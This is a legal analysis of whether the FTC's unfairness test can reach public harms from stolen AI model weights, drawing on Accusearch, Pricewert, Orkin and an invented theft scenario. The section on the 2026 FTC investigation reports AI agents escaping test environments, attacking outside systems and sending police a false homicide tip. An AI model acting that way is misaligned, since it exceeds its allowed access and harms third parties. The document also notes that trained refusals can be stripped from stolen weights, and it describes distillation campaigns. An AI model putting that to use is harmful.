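# Can the FTC's unfairness test reach public harms from stolen AI model weights?

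## The unfairness test and the theft of model weights

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition law and the country's general consumer-protection law. Its consumer powers come from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The ban names no industry, and the FTC has used it against a tractor maker, a termite-control firm, lenders and, over the past two decades, companies that protect personal data poorly. No known court ruling or FTC decision addresses whether the FTC could also use the ban against a company that builds advanced AI and protects the AI itself poorly, so any answer has to draw on cases about other things.

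"Unfair" and "deceptive" are separate grounds for FTC action. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a seller misled buyers about something that mattered to their choice, but it doesn't have to weigh any good the claim may have done. J. Howard Beales, a former director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, describes this as a shortcut, because a false claim rarely has benefits and a company can easily avoid making one, so the FTC may presume that the harm outweighs the benefits. The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company made no claim, but it must then weigh the harm against the benefits.

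International Harvester sold tractors whose fuel could spurt out and explode, and it did not warn buyers. In 1984 the FTC held that the company's silence was unfair but not deceptive, because the accident rate was below 0.001%. The silence was still unfair because the injuries were substantial when they occurred, a warning would have cost the company very little, and buyers had no other way to learn of the danger.

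The FTC might well bring a deception case against an AI developer that falsely advertises strong protection against state hackers. It would have a much weaker basis for a case against a developer that says nothing about its security. Even false advertising would be a poor basis for addressing harm to the public, because the advertisement misleads the developer's customers, while a retired couple defrauded by someone running a stolen model never read it. Unfairness is the better ground to try for that kind of harm.

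### What the FTC has to show

Congress wrote the unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n), also called Section 5(n). Under the test, the FTC has "no authority" to declare a practice unfair unless the practice meets every condition.

The test first requires that the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers". Most of the difficulty in applying the test to stolen AI comes from this condition. There must be an injury, it must be substantial, it must fall on consumers, and the company's practice must cause it. Because the condition includes "likely to cause", the FTC can act before anyone is hurt, but it must then say how probable the injury is.

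The injury must also be "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves". The test excludes injuries that consumers could easily have avoided, for instance by buying elsewhere, because the FTC ordinarily relies on buyers' choices to discipline sellers.

The injury must also not be "outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition". Weak security does have such benefits, because it is cheaper and engineers who face fewer access controls ship products sooner. In its 1980 statement on unfairness, discussed below, the FTC said it also considers the burdens a remedy would impose, including weaker incentives to innovate.

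Congress lets the FTC treat "established public policies" as evidence, to be weighed with all the other evidence, but not as the "primary basis" for calling a practice unfair. "Established" has the fairly strict meaning the FTC gave it in 1980. The policy should be widely shared and should appear in formal sources such as statutes, court decisions or the Constitution, rather than be drawn from a general sense of the nation's values. Beales paraphrases the 1994 rule as a ban on using policy as an "independent" basis. The enacted word, "primary", is a little stricter, because it also rules out a finding of unfairness that has some evidence of injury behind it but rests mainly on policy.

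### Where the test came from

These limits came out of a political fight. The 1914 Act covered only unfair methods of competition, and Congress added consumer protection in 1938. According to Beales, for a generation afterwards the FTC mostly called bad conduct "unfair and deceptive" without trying to distinguish the two.

That changed in 1964, when the FTC, in explaining a rule on cigarette advertising, listed three factors for judging a practice unfair: whether it offends public policy; whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous; and whether it causes substantial injury to consumers, competitors or other businesses. In *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency but quoted the three factors in a footnote with apparent approval. The justices did not explain how to weigh them, and on Beales's reading even suggested that any one might be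 enough.

During the 1970s the FTC proposed a series of rules that relied on public policy and gave little weight to injury. One would have forced advertisers of over-the-counter medicines to use the exact terms that the Food and Drug Administration required on labels, with no inquiry into whether other wording hurt anybody. Another would have banned all advertising to children as immoral and contrary to general policies of protecting the young. Michael Pertschuk, then the FTC's chairman, suggested that unfairness might reach tax cheats, polluters and employers of illegal immigrants.

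Congress was so angry that it once refused to fund the FTC, which closed for several days. It also barred the agency from issuing new rules that restricted advertising on the grounds of unfairness, and it did not reauthorize the FTC for fourteen years.

Pertschuk's polluter resembles a developer with weak security, because both may harm people who never bought anything from them. Beales, a critic of the 1970s FTC, objects that the agency relied on a policy instead of proof that anyone had been harmed, and that it ignored the costs of its bans. He does not claim that Congress excluded all cases like the polluter's, or argue that harm to outsiders can never count.

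The FTC retreated in its 1980 statement, a letter of 17 December 1980 to Senators Wendell Ford and John Danforth signed by all five commissioners. The statement made unjustified consumer injury the agency's main concern and set out the three requirements that Congress later adopted. The injury must be substantial, not outweighed by benefits, and not reasonably avoidable by consumers. The FTC dropped "immoral or unscrupulous" conduct as an independent ground, noting that it had never relied on that factor alone. It would now use public policy mainly as evidence about injury, though a sufficiently clear policy could still settle the question of injury without further proof.

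In a 1982 letter to Senators Packwood and Kasten, the FTC recommended a statutory definition of unfairness and described public policy as additional evidence rather than a separate ground for finding a practice unfair. In 1994, Congress barred the FTC from using public policy as the "primary basis" for such a finding. The FTC therefore has to begin with an injury to consumers rather than with the national interest. This matters a good deal when the stolen object is one that Washington regards as a strategic asset.

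### What a thief gets

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the weights as billions of parameters that the developer adjusts during training and that represent the model's knowledge. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model.

Most leading US developers keep their model weights to themselves. Customers instead send questions over the internet and receive answers, so the developer can screen requests, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Anthropic did so after finding that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News attributes the discovery partly to the company's closed system.

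Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can change these models and run them on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what users do with them. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such a model are "effectively meaningless" because users can get around them.

Cappos was talking about models that developers release on purpose, but his reasoning also applies to stolen ones, because the thief has the same kind of file. Some safeguards, such as request filters, usage logs and account bans, run on the developer's servers, so a thief can run the model without them. Others are refusals that the model learned in training and that are part of the weights themselves. Anyone who has the weights can remove these refusals by training the model further or editing the numbers directly.

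The developer also cannot get the copy back. After an ordinary breach, a company can reset passwords and a bank can issue new cards, which makes the stolen information much less valuable. A developer has no equivalent way to devalue stolen model weights. Repairing the security weakness keeps out later thieves but doesn't affect the copy already taken, which runs without any connection to the developer and can be duplicated like any other file. The copy does lose value over time as newer models overtake it.

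### Theft, distillation and hijacked accounts

Public discussion of "stolen" AI often concerns distillation rather than the theft of weights. A distiller opens accounts, asks another model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, without ever obtaining the other model's weights.

There is plenty of evidence of distillation. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had run large campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Two months later, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that much of China's apparent AI progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Neither the warning nor the committee's finding shows that anyone copied a weight file.

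The difference between distillation and weight theft matters for an unfairness case because the FTC has to identify a practice and connect it to an injury. Distillation happens through paid or fraudulent use of the product, and the practices that might prevent it are identity checks and limits on suspicious accounts. In weight theft, someone breaks in and takes the model file. The practices that prevent it concern who inside the company can reach the file, how the company stores it and whether anyone would notice a huge outgoing transfer. A developer could be good at preventing one and bad at preventing the other. A distiller also gets only an imitation of the model, and the developer can cut it off partway through, whereas a thief gets the model itself.

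Criminals also steal login credentials to run up usage on other people's paid AI accounts and resell it, a practice Google's security researchers call LLMjacking. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports Google's finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million in total at some organizations. LLMjacking does not involve taking the weights, and its victims are easy to find because they are billed for the usage.

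### How often weights have been stolen

Few thefts of weights are publicly known, Reuters noted when it reported on letters that Congressman Ro Khanna sent on 30 September 2026 to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reports that he asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of the security meant to stop it.

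Khanna warned that a hostile non-state group that stole an advanced model might endanger all of humanity, and that a theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead in AI. Both are harms to the public at large rather than financial losses to OpenAI or Google customers, the kind of injury the FTC is used to proving.

The closest reported case to a weight theft since then happened at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. On 24 October, intruders got in again through an outside cloud provider and reached its development machines. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company later admitted the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of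 accounts. A Taiwanese account, *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), describes the incomplete models more specifically as incomplete model weights.

The Fireworks case is a weak precedent for the scenario that worries Khanna. Investigators attributed the first breach to a criminal group seeking money, and no report lists a leading developer's finished model among the losses. It is also unclear whether anyone could run an "incomplete" model. The case is more useful for its timing, because Fireworks at first found no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models and corrected itself about a month later.

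A short list of known thefts is poor evidence that thefts are rare, because a company may not notice a theft and may have little obligation to disclose one. State breach-notification laws generally apply to the loss of personal data, not model weights. Developers appear to take the danger seriously. Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock-market listing that it had delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model to strengthen its safeguards against theft of weights and other intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The company lost more than a month of training to security concerns, though this does not show how likely a theft is at any particular company.

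### A breach with no names in it

The Fireworks breaches also produced a familiar kind of data-security case. Uber told state authorities that an intruder at one of its suppliers had taken drivers' personal details and licence information. Press reports identified the supplier as Fireworks. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that the breach affected 2,567 people in Massachusetts, 3,430 in South Carolina and 1,873 in Rhode Island. Uber wrote to those affected and offered them credit monitoring.

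In such an unfairness case, a company carelessly guarded information about particular people, and a thief took it. The thief can now open accounts in their names or drain the ones they have. The FTC can count these people because each has a row in the stolen file, and it can ask them how much money they lost and how many hours they spent on the phone with their bank.

The drivers were connected to the breach through the data, but they were not customers of Fireworks. They dealt with Uber, and many had presumably never heard of its supplier. So even a familiar kind of breach can injure people who had no dealings with the business that failed them.

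When a foreign state copies only a model's weights, that tie is missing. The stolen file contains no names, card numbers or addresses, and the product still works for customers as before. Any injury comes later, through what someone does with the model, and the people harmed don't appear in the developer's records, so the developer has nobody to notify. A woman who loses money to a fraudster months afterwards will probably never learn which model generated the messages that fooled her.

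### An invented theft

The following example uses one fixed set of facts to show how each part of the test applies to such a breach. The example is invented, and its round numbers are not estimates of real risk.

A US developer of a frontier model knows of a weakness in the systems that protect its weights and doesn't fix it. Each year the weakness remains, there is a 10% chance that a foreign state copies the weights. The state takes no customer data. If it copies the weights, there is a 30% chance that criminals then get the model from it, through a sale, a leak or a second theft, and use it for 24 months.

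If criminals obtain the model, 5 million Americans lose $100 each to fraud. There is also a 1% chance that someone uses the model in an attack that kills 10,000 people. The United States suffers a further harm as soon as the state has the weights, even if criminals never get them. Its position against a rival weakens by an amount nobody can price.

| Harm | What has to happen | Chance from each year the weakness stays open | Size if it happens |
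|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud losses | The state copies the weights, and criminals obtain them | 3% | $500 million, at $100 from each of 5 million people |
| Mass-casualty risk | The state copies the weights, criminals obtain them, and an attack follows | 0.03% | 10,000 deaths |
| Strategic loss | The state copies the weights | 10% | No price, and no identifiable victim |

The percentages come from multiplying the probabilities of each step. A 10% chance of theft times a 30% chance of a leak after theft gives a 3% chance of both. One hundredth of that is 0.03%, or about one in 3,300.

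The three harms were chosen to differ in ways that matter under the statute. Fraud losses look the most like the cases the FTC already handles, because money is taken from people's accounts, but each person loses little and most of the victims are bystanders. A mass-casualty event would do enormous harm but is very unlikely in any given year. The strategic loss is the most probable of the three and the hardest to describe as an injury to any consumer.

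In every row, the FTC would have to call the same practice unfair, namely the developer's decision to leave a known weakness open. The agency has no case against the foreign state under this test, and the fraudsters are a matter for prosecutors.

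## Whether members of the public count as injured consumers

Almost none of the people hurt in the hypothetical theft have ever done business with the developer, but the FTC would have to show that they are "consumers", because Congress used that word rather than "persons", "citizens" or "the public".

A customer is someone who buys or uses the developer's own product. A consumer, in ordinary English, is someone who buys or uses goods and services from anyone. A bystander is someone harmed by a business they have no dealings with. The same person can be both a consumer and a bystander. For example, a retired couple defrauded with a stolen model are bystanders if they have no connection with the developer, but they are also consumers because they shop, pay for a phone and keep a bank account.

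Congress did not define "consumer" in the FTC Act, and its definitions in other laws differ. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers credit files, defines a consumer as "an individual". The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, which covers product warranties, defines a consumer mainly as the buyer of a product or someone who acquires it while the warranty lasts. A judge could reasonably adopt either meaning.

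### The argument for coverage

The argument for counting the public is that a person can suffer consumer injury without being the defendant's customer, and that almost everyone is a consumer of something. Harm to members of the public would then be harm to consumers, even if they had never heard of the developer.

The text supports the first premise, since Congress wrote "consumers" and not "the company's customers". The FTC read its power this way even before Congress enacted the test. Its 1980 statement cited, as an example of an unwarranted safety risk, a case against Philip Morris, which had handed out free razor blades in a way that let small children, who had bought nothing, get hold of them. But the company settled, so no court ruled on the point.

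The better evidence comes from two lawsuits in which the victims had no dealings with the defendant.

### Accusearch and the phone records

From February 2003 to January 2006, Accusearch sold the call records of private individuals through its website, Abika.com. A buyer paid a fee and named someone else's phone number, and Accusearch passed the order to an outside researcher, who sent back a list of that person's calls. Federal law barred phone companies from disclosing such records without the subscriber's consent, so obtaining them almost always meant that someone broke that law or got around it by fraud or theft.

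Abika.com's buyers got the phone records they paid for, and the subscribers whose records were sold suffered the harm. In 2007 Judge William Downes, of the federal trial court in Wyoming, ruled for the FTC without a trial. According to the FTC (2008), he found that stalkers and abusers had put some subscribers in danger and that the disclosures caused economic harm, including the cost of changing phone companies. He also found that subscribers had no way to protect themselves, because Abika.com sold their records despite their considerable efforts to keep the records private. Samson's *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch, Inc., d/b/a Abika.com, and Jay Patel*, a lawyer's summary of the ruling, quotes Downes calling the website's buyers "end-consumers" and the subscribers consumers as well, so he evidently did not reserve the word for a company's own customers.

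Accusearch appealed to the Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals and lost. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc*, Hartz (2009) noted that the company did not challenge the trial judge's analysis of the unfairness elements. It argued instead that it had broken no law, that only the Federal Communications Commission could enforce the phone-records statute, and that it was immune under a law protecting websites from liability for other people's content. The court rejected all three arguments. On the first, Hartz held that a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it, which would help the FTC against an AI developer.

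Nobody in the appeal disputed that the subscribers were consumers, and courts generally don't treat a point the parties took for granted as binding precedent. Still, Accusearch had a strong reason to argue that people outside its customer base didn't count. Its failure to do so is weak evidence that they do, since its lawyers may have thought the argument hopeless.

A more serious limit on *Accusearch* is that the victims were phone companies' customers. Their records existed because they had bought phone service, and changing carriers was part of the harm the disclosures caused them. The victims in *FTC v. Neovi*, where fraudsters used a website to create checks on other people's bank accounts, were likewise customers of their banks. Those in *FTC v. Wyndham*, where hackers stole hotel guests' card details, had stayed at hotels carrying the defendant's brand. *Accusearch* is good support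 for counting people who never dealt with the defendant, but it leaves open whether the injury must be connected to something the victim bought or used.

### Pricewert and the public at large

The FTC came closer to claiming harm to everybody in its 2009 case against Pricewert, which traded as 3FN. Pricewert rented out internet servers, many of them in California, and the FTC alleged that criminals ran most of what was on them, including phishing sites, spyware and child pornography. Some used the servers to control botnets, which are networks of other people's computers that a criminal has infected and can command remotely. In one chat log, a customer told Pricewert's head of programming that he controlled 200,000 infected computers and wanted help setting them up, and the head of programming agreed to help.

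The owners of those computers had no dealings with Pricewert, and neither did the much larger number of people who received spam from the infected machines. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2009) alleged harm to both groups. It described the wider harm from botnets as "massive consumer injury to the public at large", which treats the public as consumers. The FTC would have to do the same in a case about stolen weights. The complaint's two formal charges, though, used the statute's wording and alleged injury "to consumers".

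No opposing lawyer challenged the phrase in court. The court ordered Pricewert's servers disconnected on 2 June 2009, after a hearing without the company's lawyers. The order took down more than 15,000 websites, according to Ramasastry's *The FTC Goes to Court to Ban a Rogue Web Host* (2009). Two weeks later the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2009) found that the FTC was likely to prove its unfairness claim. Pricewert denied in a press release that it had knowingly served criminals, but it never answered the complaint and so lost by default.

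Judge Ronald Whyte of the US District Court for the Northern District of California made the ban permanent in April 2010. His *Order Appointing Liquidating Receiver and Entering Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2010) finds in a single sentence that the FTC's facts amounted to a valid claim, and it does not discuss who counts as a consumer.

The judge did not have to count the victims to set the payment either. In the court's *Order Determining Amount of Disgorgement for Default Judgment* (2010), he started from a statement by a purported representative of Pricewert that its profits were at most $30,000 a month over six years. He assumed that half came from illegal business and set the payment at $1.08 million, payable to the US Treasury. The FTC had asked for twice as much.

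When the FTC (2010) announced the result, it said that Pricewert had harmed consumers and mentioned thousands of infected computers, but it did not repeat the claim about the public at large. The case therefore shows little more than that the FTC was willing to plead harm to the public and that one judge saw no obvious defect in the pleading. Pricewert was also an unusually easy target, since its own staff had helped criminals run botnets. A leading AI developer would defend itself in court and would probably contest the meaning of "consumers" early on.

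### Hurt as a consumer or hurt as a citizen

Those lawyers could accept that nearly everyone is a consumer and deny that it matters. Most American adults are drivers, but nobody would call it an injury to drivers when one of them slips in the bath. Similarly, a person killed in a biological attack may be a consumer without having been harmed as one. On this view, the argument for coverage relies on two meanings of "consumer", first a role that people sometimes occupy and then everybody.

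The FTC could reply that some words describe a person all the time. A child hit by a car is an injured child, whatever he was doing in the road. If "consumer" works like "child", every injury to an individual is an injury to a consumer. The definition in the Fair Credit Reporting Act shows that Congress sometimes uses the word this way. Congress also could easily have written "injury to consumers in their purchases", but did not.

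The developer would next argue that "consumers" has to exclude some people. Courts try to give effect to the words Congress chose, and Congress used "the public" elsewhere in Section 5, so it could have used that phrase here if it meant the public.

The FTC can argue that the word "consumers" sets some limit even if it includes every living person. The agency's 1964 factors also covered harm to competitors and other businesses, which Congress left out of the statutory test in 1994. So the word excludes a rival firm that loses sales, and it excludes a government or a nation as such.

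The harder problem for the FTC is that this answer would greatly expand its authority. A chemical plant may leak into a river, a trucking company may send out exhausted drivers, and a builder may leave a crane unsecured. These are all practices in commerce, and they can injure people who had no chance to protect themselves. If every individual is a consumer at every moment, the FTC could pursue all of them as consumer-protection cases, alongside the agencies Congress created to regulate pollution, road safety and workplace safety. After Pertschuk's talk of pursuing polluters, Congress seems unlikely to have meant to leave the FTC with that much power.

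Averitt's *Draft for an FTC Policy Statement on The Prohibitions Against 'Unfair' Business* (2024) argues for a narrower power. It says unfairness law protects a market in which buyers can choose freely and can't be used directly to pursue "other social or political goals". In one example, a mining company does not install legally required pollution controls. Averitt would call this a possible case of unfair competition, because the company avoids a cost that its rivals pay, but he would usually leave it to the Environmental Protection Agency. His analysis does not consider the people living near the mine. The proposal doesn't bind the FTC or any court. His view that an unfair practice must distort a buyer's choice also bears on the separate condition of whether victims could have avoided the harm.

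The narrow reading also has awkward results. If a badly made gas heater explodes and kills both the woman who bought it and the man in the flat next door, it would be strange for the FTC to count only her death. The toddler with the free razor blade would also be a doubtful case, though someone did deliver a consumer product to the child's home. A stolen model that an attacker runs in secret is further from the marketplace than either the heater or the razor blade.

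The FTC once declined to make a rule about a possible danger to everybody. It had received a petition to require fuller disclosure about aerosol propellants while scientists were studying the safety of fluorocarbons, and it refused because other scientific and legislative bodies were better placed to deal with the subject. It did not say that the people at risk weren't consumers, so the refusal doesn't support either reading of "consumer". It does suggest that the agency would hesitate to take charge of biological or military dangers.

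### The three harms in the invented theft

The table shows who would count as injured under each meaning of "consumers" for each of the three harms. It does not address whether the injury is substantial or likely enough.

| Harm | Only the developer's customers count | Anyone injured while buying or using something counts | Every individual counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud losses | Only victims who happen to be customers | Most victims | All individual victims |
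| Mass-casualty risk | Only victims who happen to be customers | Few victims, depending on the attack | All victims |
| Strategic loss | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, unless individuals suffer a further loss |

*Accusearch* is strong evidence against limiting "consumers" to the developer's customers. The fraud losses should then count under either of the other meanings, because people usually lose money to fraud while trying to buy or invest in something, or through a bank account or card. A grandmother who sends $100 to a scammer who sounds like her grandson fits less neatly, since she isn't buying anything. But the FTC treats impersonation as ordinary consumer fraud, and few judges are likely to object.

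It is much less certain that the 10,000 deaths would count as consumer injury. If the injury must be connected with buying or using something, the result could depend on how the attacker kills. People who drink from a poisoned water supply are injured as users of a utility they pay for, while people who catch an engineered virus in a public park are not. There seems to be little reason for a developer's legal duty to depend on that difference, so a judge might prefer to count every individual. Another judge might well refuse, out of concern that the unfairness test would then also cover pollution and road accidents. Neither *Accusearch* nor *Pricewert* settles the question.

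The strategic loss is not a consumer injury under any meaning of "consumer". A weaker position against a rival state injures the United States, which is not an individual and has not bought anything. The FTC could try to trace the loss to households through higher prices or lost jobs, but those would be separate injuries, and it would have to prove each one.

### Small firms, governments and people abroad

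Small firms bear some of the fraud losses. Their losses would not count if a consumer had to be an individual, but courts have not read Section 5 so strictly. In *FTC v. Inc21* (2010), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a scheme to bill "tens of thousands of businesses and consumers" through their phone bills was both deceptive and unfair. The judge's wording doesn't settle whether businesses are consumers, since it lists the two separately, but he evidently did not think that having many firms among the victims was an obstacle to liability.

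Averitt explains the practice by the role a firm plays. He writes that the FTC mostly uses its consumer-protection power for individuals and small businesses as purchasers, and may sometimes need to protect large companies in that role too. Under this approach, a bakery that pays a fake invoice for flour would count as an injured consumer. A rival AI company that loses sales to a cheap service built on the stolen model would not, because it is harmed as a competitor. The developer would not count either, although it is the most obvious victim of the theft.

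It is less clear whether governments count as injured consumers. In requesting the emergency order against Pricewert, the FTC (2009) cited 22 attacks on NASA computers from addresses that Pricewert controlled. A NASA investigator estimated the cost of repairs at more than $14,000. The FTC used the figure to show the scale of the damage and did not charge a separate injury to the government. An agency with infected computers arguably resembles a business customer, since it also buys equipment and internet service. That argument would not cover police, emergency medicine or a military response, which would probably make up most of the public spending after a mass-casualty attack. Taxpayers pay for these things, but if that made them injured consumers, every cost to the state would be a consumer injury.

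Living outside the United States does not by itself exclude victims. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, which amended Section 5, lets the FTC act against unfair practices in foreign commerce if they cause or are likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury within the United States, or if they involve material conduct there. A US developer that leaves its own systems exposed would normally meet the second condition. The Act also allows restitution to foreign victims where the FTC has power to seek restitution at all. Congress last renewed the Act in 2020, and it is set to expire on 30 September 2027.

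Counting foreign victims could matter a good deal after a theft of weights, since whoever holds the model can use it against people in any country. Pricewert's customer said that only 15% of his 200,000 infected computers were in the United States, Europe and Australia, which would put about 170,000 elsewhere. The fraud losses in the hypothetical theft include only those of Americans, so foreign victims' losses would add to the total. Those victims would still have to be consumers, because the SAFE WEB Act extends the FTC's geographical reach but does not change the injury that Section 5(n) requires.

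### Why the "interest of the public" is not enough

Section 5(b) allows the FTC to issue an administrative complaint only if it appears to the agency that a proceeding "would be to the interest of the public". Stopping a hostile state from obtaining a dangerous AI model would seem to meet this requirement easily, but that would not make up for any doubt about whether consumers are injured.

The Supreme Court's reading of the phrase in *FTC v. Klesner* (1929) gives little support to that idea. Klesner sold window shades in Washington under the name "Shade Shop", which a competitor was already using, and the FTC took up the competitor's complaint. The Court held that this was essentially a private quarrel and that the public interest had to be "specific and substantial" to justify a proceeding. Averitt accordingly treats the condition as a limit that keeps the FTC out of private disputes.

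Section 5(b) governs whether a case deserves the agency's attention, and Section 5(n) governs whether the practice is unfair. The FTC must satisfy both in an administrative case. Congress added the consumer-injury condition in 1994, sixty-five years after *Klesner*. If a strong public interest could replace that injury, the condition would no longer limit the FTC in the cases where it most wanted to act.

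*Klesner* is more useful to the FTC on the fraud losses. The Court accepted that stopping a practice can be in the public interest when the total loss is serious but each person loses too little to sue. Five million people who lose $100 each fit that description. They also have a much better claim to be consumers than the United States does.

### Who decides what the word means

If the FTC and a developer disagreed about what "consumers" means, a court would decide. For forty years, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to use their own judgment. They may still give weight to an agency's interpretation if it is well reasoned or has been consistent over many years.

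Under that approach, a phrase in the *Pricewert* complaint that no one contested would not carry much weight, though the FTC's longer record of protecting small firms might carry more. The agency could argue that Congress deliberately left "unfair" vague for the FTC to define, and *Loper Bright* allows such delegation. But "consumers" appears in a provision that Congress added to restrict the agency, so a judge would probably hesitate to let the agency decide how far the restriction goes.

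The change is smaller for the FTC than for some other agencies. The FTC already acknowledged in 1980 that the Supreme Court had repeatedly left the final definition of unfairness to judges. A court would still respect the FTC's findings of fact after an administrative hearing, such as how many people lost money, but whether those people are consumers under the statute is a question of law.

### The 2026 investigation

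The FTC may soon have to take a position on some of these questions. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risk their technology poses to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation had begun that summer, after AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. None of the reported incidents was a theft of model weights.

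On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson said the demands concerned "potential consumer protection violations". Infobae reports that the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, and that an FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The spokesperson did not confirm whether OpenAI's executives were among them. The investigation also covers METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to examine their safety incidents.

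Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Reuters in September that companies should answer for the harm their chatbots do. He added that logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. He was discussing who is responsible for a system that a company runs itself, and said little about a stolen copy that someone else runs or about which victims count. By early November the FTC had filed no case against Anthropic or OpenAI and had not said whether it was considering unfairness, deception or both.

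Several of the known victims would be hard to fit into an unfairness case. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* lists an OpenAI attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with intrusions into government websites and a false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. None of these organisations was harmed as a customer of the developer. To rely on these incidents, the FTC would have to explain why a technology company or a police department is a consumer, or find individuals whom the incidents injured.

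The FTC might be able to avoid deciding whether Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police are consumers by bringing a deception case instead. The October demands also cover marketing materials and privacy policies, which could support a claim that the companies misled their own customers about safety.

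## Which public harms are substantial injuries

A retired couple who lose $100 to a fraudster may well be consumers, but the FTC must also show that their injury is "substantial", another word Congress left undefined. The FTC's then chairwoman, Ramirez (2016), pointed out in *In the Matter of LabMD, Inc* that the Senate committee reporting on the 1994 law said it meant to codify the principles of the 1980 statement. The agency and the courts therefore still use that statement to decide which kinds of harm qualify.

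In its 1980 Policy Statement on Unfairness, the FTC wrote that it was not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms". It said most substantial injuries cost people money, as when a furnace company's servicemen took home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought parts or services. "Unwarranted health and safety risks" can also qualify. Emotional harm ordinarily can't, so the FTC would not ban an advertisement merely because it offended some viewers. The agency said it might make an exception in extreme cases where it could clearly show a tangible injury, and it compared these to harassing late-night calls from debt collectors.

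In a footnote, the FTC widened the test so that an injury may be substantial if many people each suffer a little, or if the practice creates "a significant risk of concrete harm". The first addition matters most for the fraud losses in the hypothetical theft. The second covers injuries that have not happened yet, although courts disagree about how it fits with the statutory word "likely".

Financial losses from fraud and deaths from a mass-casualty attack are familiar kinds of injury. The strategic loss resembles none of the FTC's examples. The agency would also fail if it relied on the fear many Americans might feel on learning that a hostile state had copied a powerful model, because that fear, however reasonable, is ordinary emotional harm.

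### Small losses to many people

The main authority for adding up small losses is a case involving Orkin, a pest-control company. Between 1966 and early 1975, Orkin sold contracts that promised "lifetime" protection of a building against termites for a fixed annual fee. In early 1980 its president wrote a memo on whether to raise the fees anyway. He estimated that an increase could bring in about $2.3 million in extra income, but listed as risks customer lawsuits, trouble with state regulators and the possibility that longer-serving employees would feel the company was going back on its word.

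That August, Orkin began notifying about 207,000 customers that their fees would go up by 40% or to $25, whichever was greater. By August 1984 it had raised the fees of about 142,902 of them, and it estimated the extra revenue through 1984 at $7,515,674. That is roughly $53 per customer over four years, or $13 a year.

The FTC ruled the increases unfair, and Orkin appealed. In *Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Clark (1988) upheld the ruling for the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals. He accepted that each customer's loss might be small in any one year but held that the injury was substantial because Orkin had collected more than $7 million that it had no right to.

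In the hypothetical theft, 5 million people lose $100 each. The $500 million total is about 67 times the sum in *Orkin*, and each victim loses nearly twice as much as the average Orkin customer did. If the thefts and frauds happen as described, a developer could hardly argue that the total is too small to be a substantial injury.

The company could argue that the FTC should not add the victims' losses together. Orkin made one decision, sent one kind of notice, and collected the money itself, whereas the fraud victims lose money to many criminals running different schemes over 24 months. But this objection is about causation, because the statute concerns the injury that the company's practice causes. If leaving the weakness open caused all these frauds, there is no obvious reason to count each one separately, and if it didn't, the FTC loses however large the total is.

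Proving the total would also be harder than in *Orkin*, where the company's own records showed what it had charged. Nobody keeps a list of the people defrauded with a particular AI model. The FTC would have to estimate how many frauds involved the stolen copy and how many of those would have happened anyway with another model. In Ramirez's view, the FTC need not quantify a risk precisely, so long as it gains an overall understanding of the danger to consumers. That view would help if the estimate were uncertain, but the FTC would still need some evidence connecting the frauds to the stolen model.

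Refunds from banks would reduce the money lost but might not end the injury. In *FTC v. Neovi*, the case about fraudulent checks, the Ninth Circuit counted the time and trouble victims spent getting their money back. If 5 million people each spent an afternoon calling their bank to recover $100, the lost time would be worth a good deal.

In *Orkin*, the company said it had relied in good faith on its lawyers' advice. Judge Clark held that this was irrelevant, because unfairness depends on the injury to consumers, not on the company's state of mind. A developer's sincere belief that its security was adequate would therefore not make the fraud losses any less substantial.

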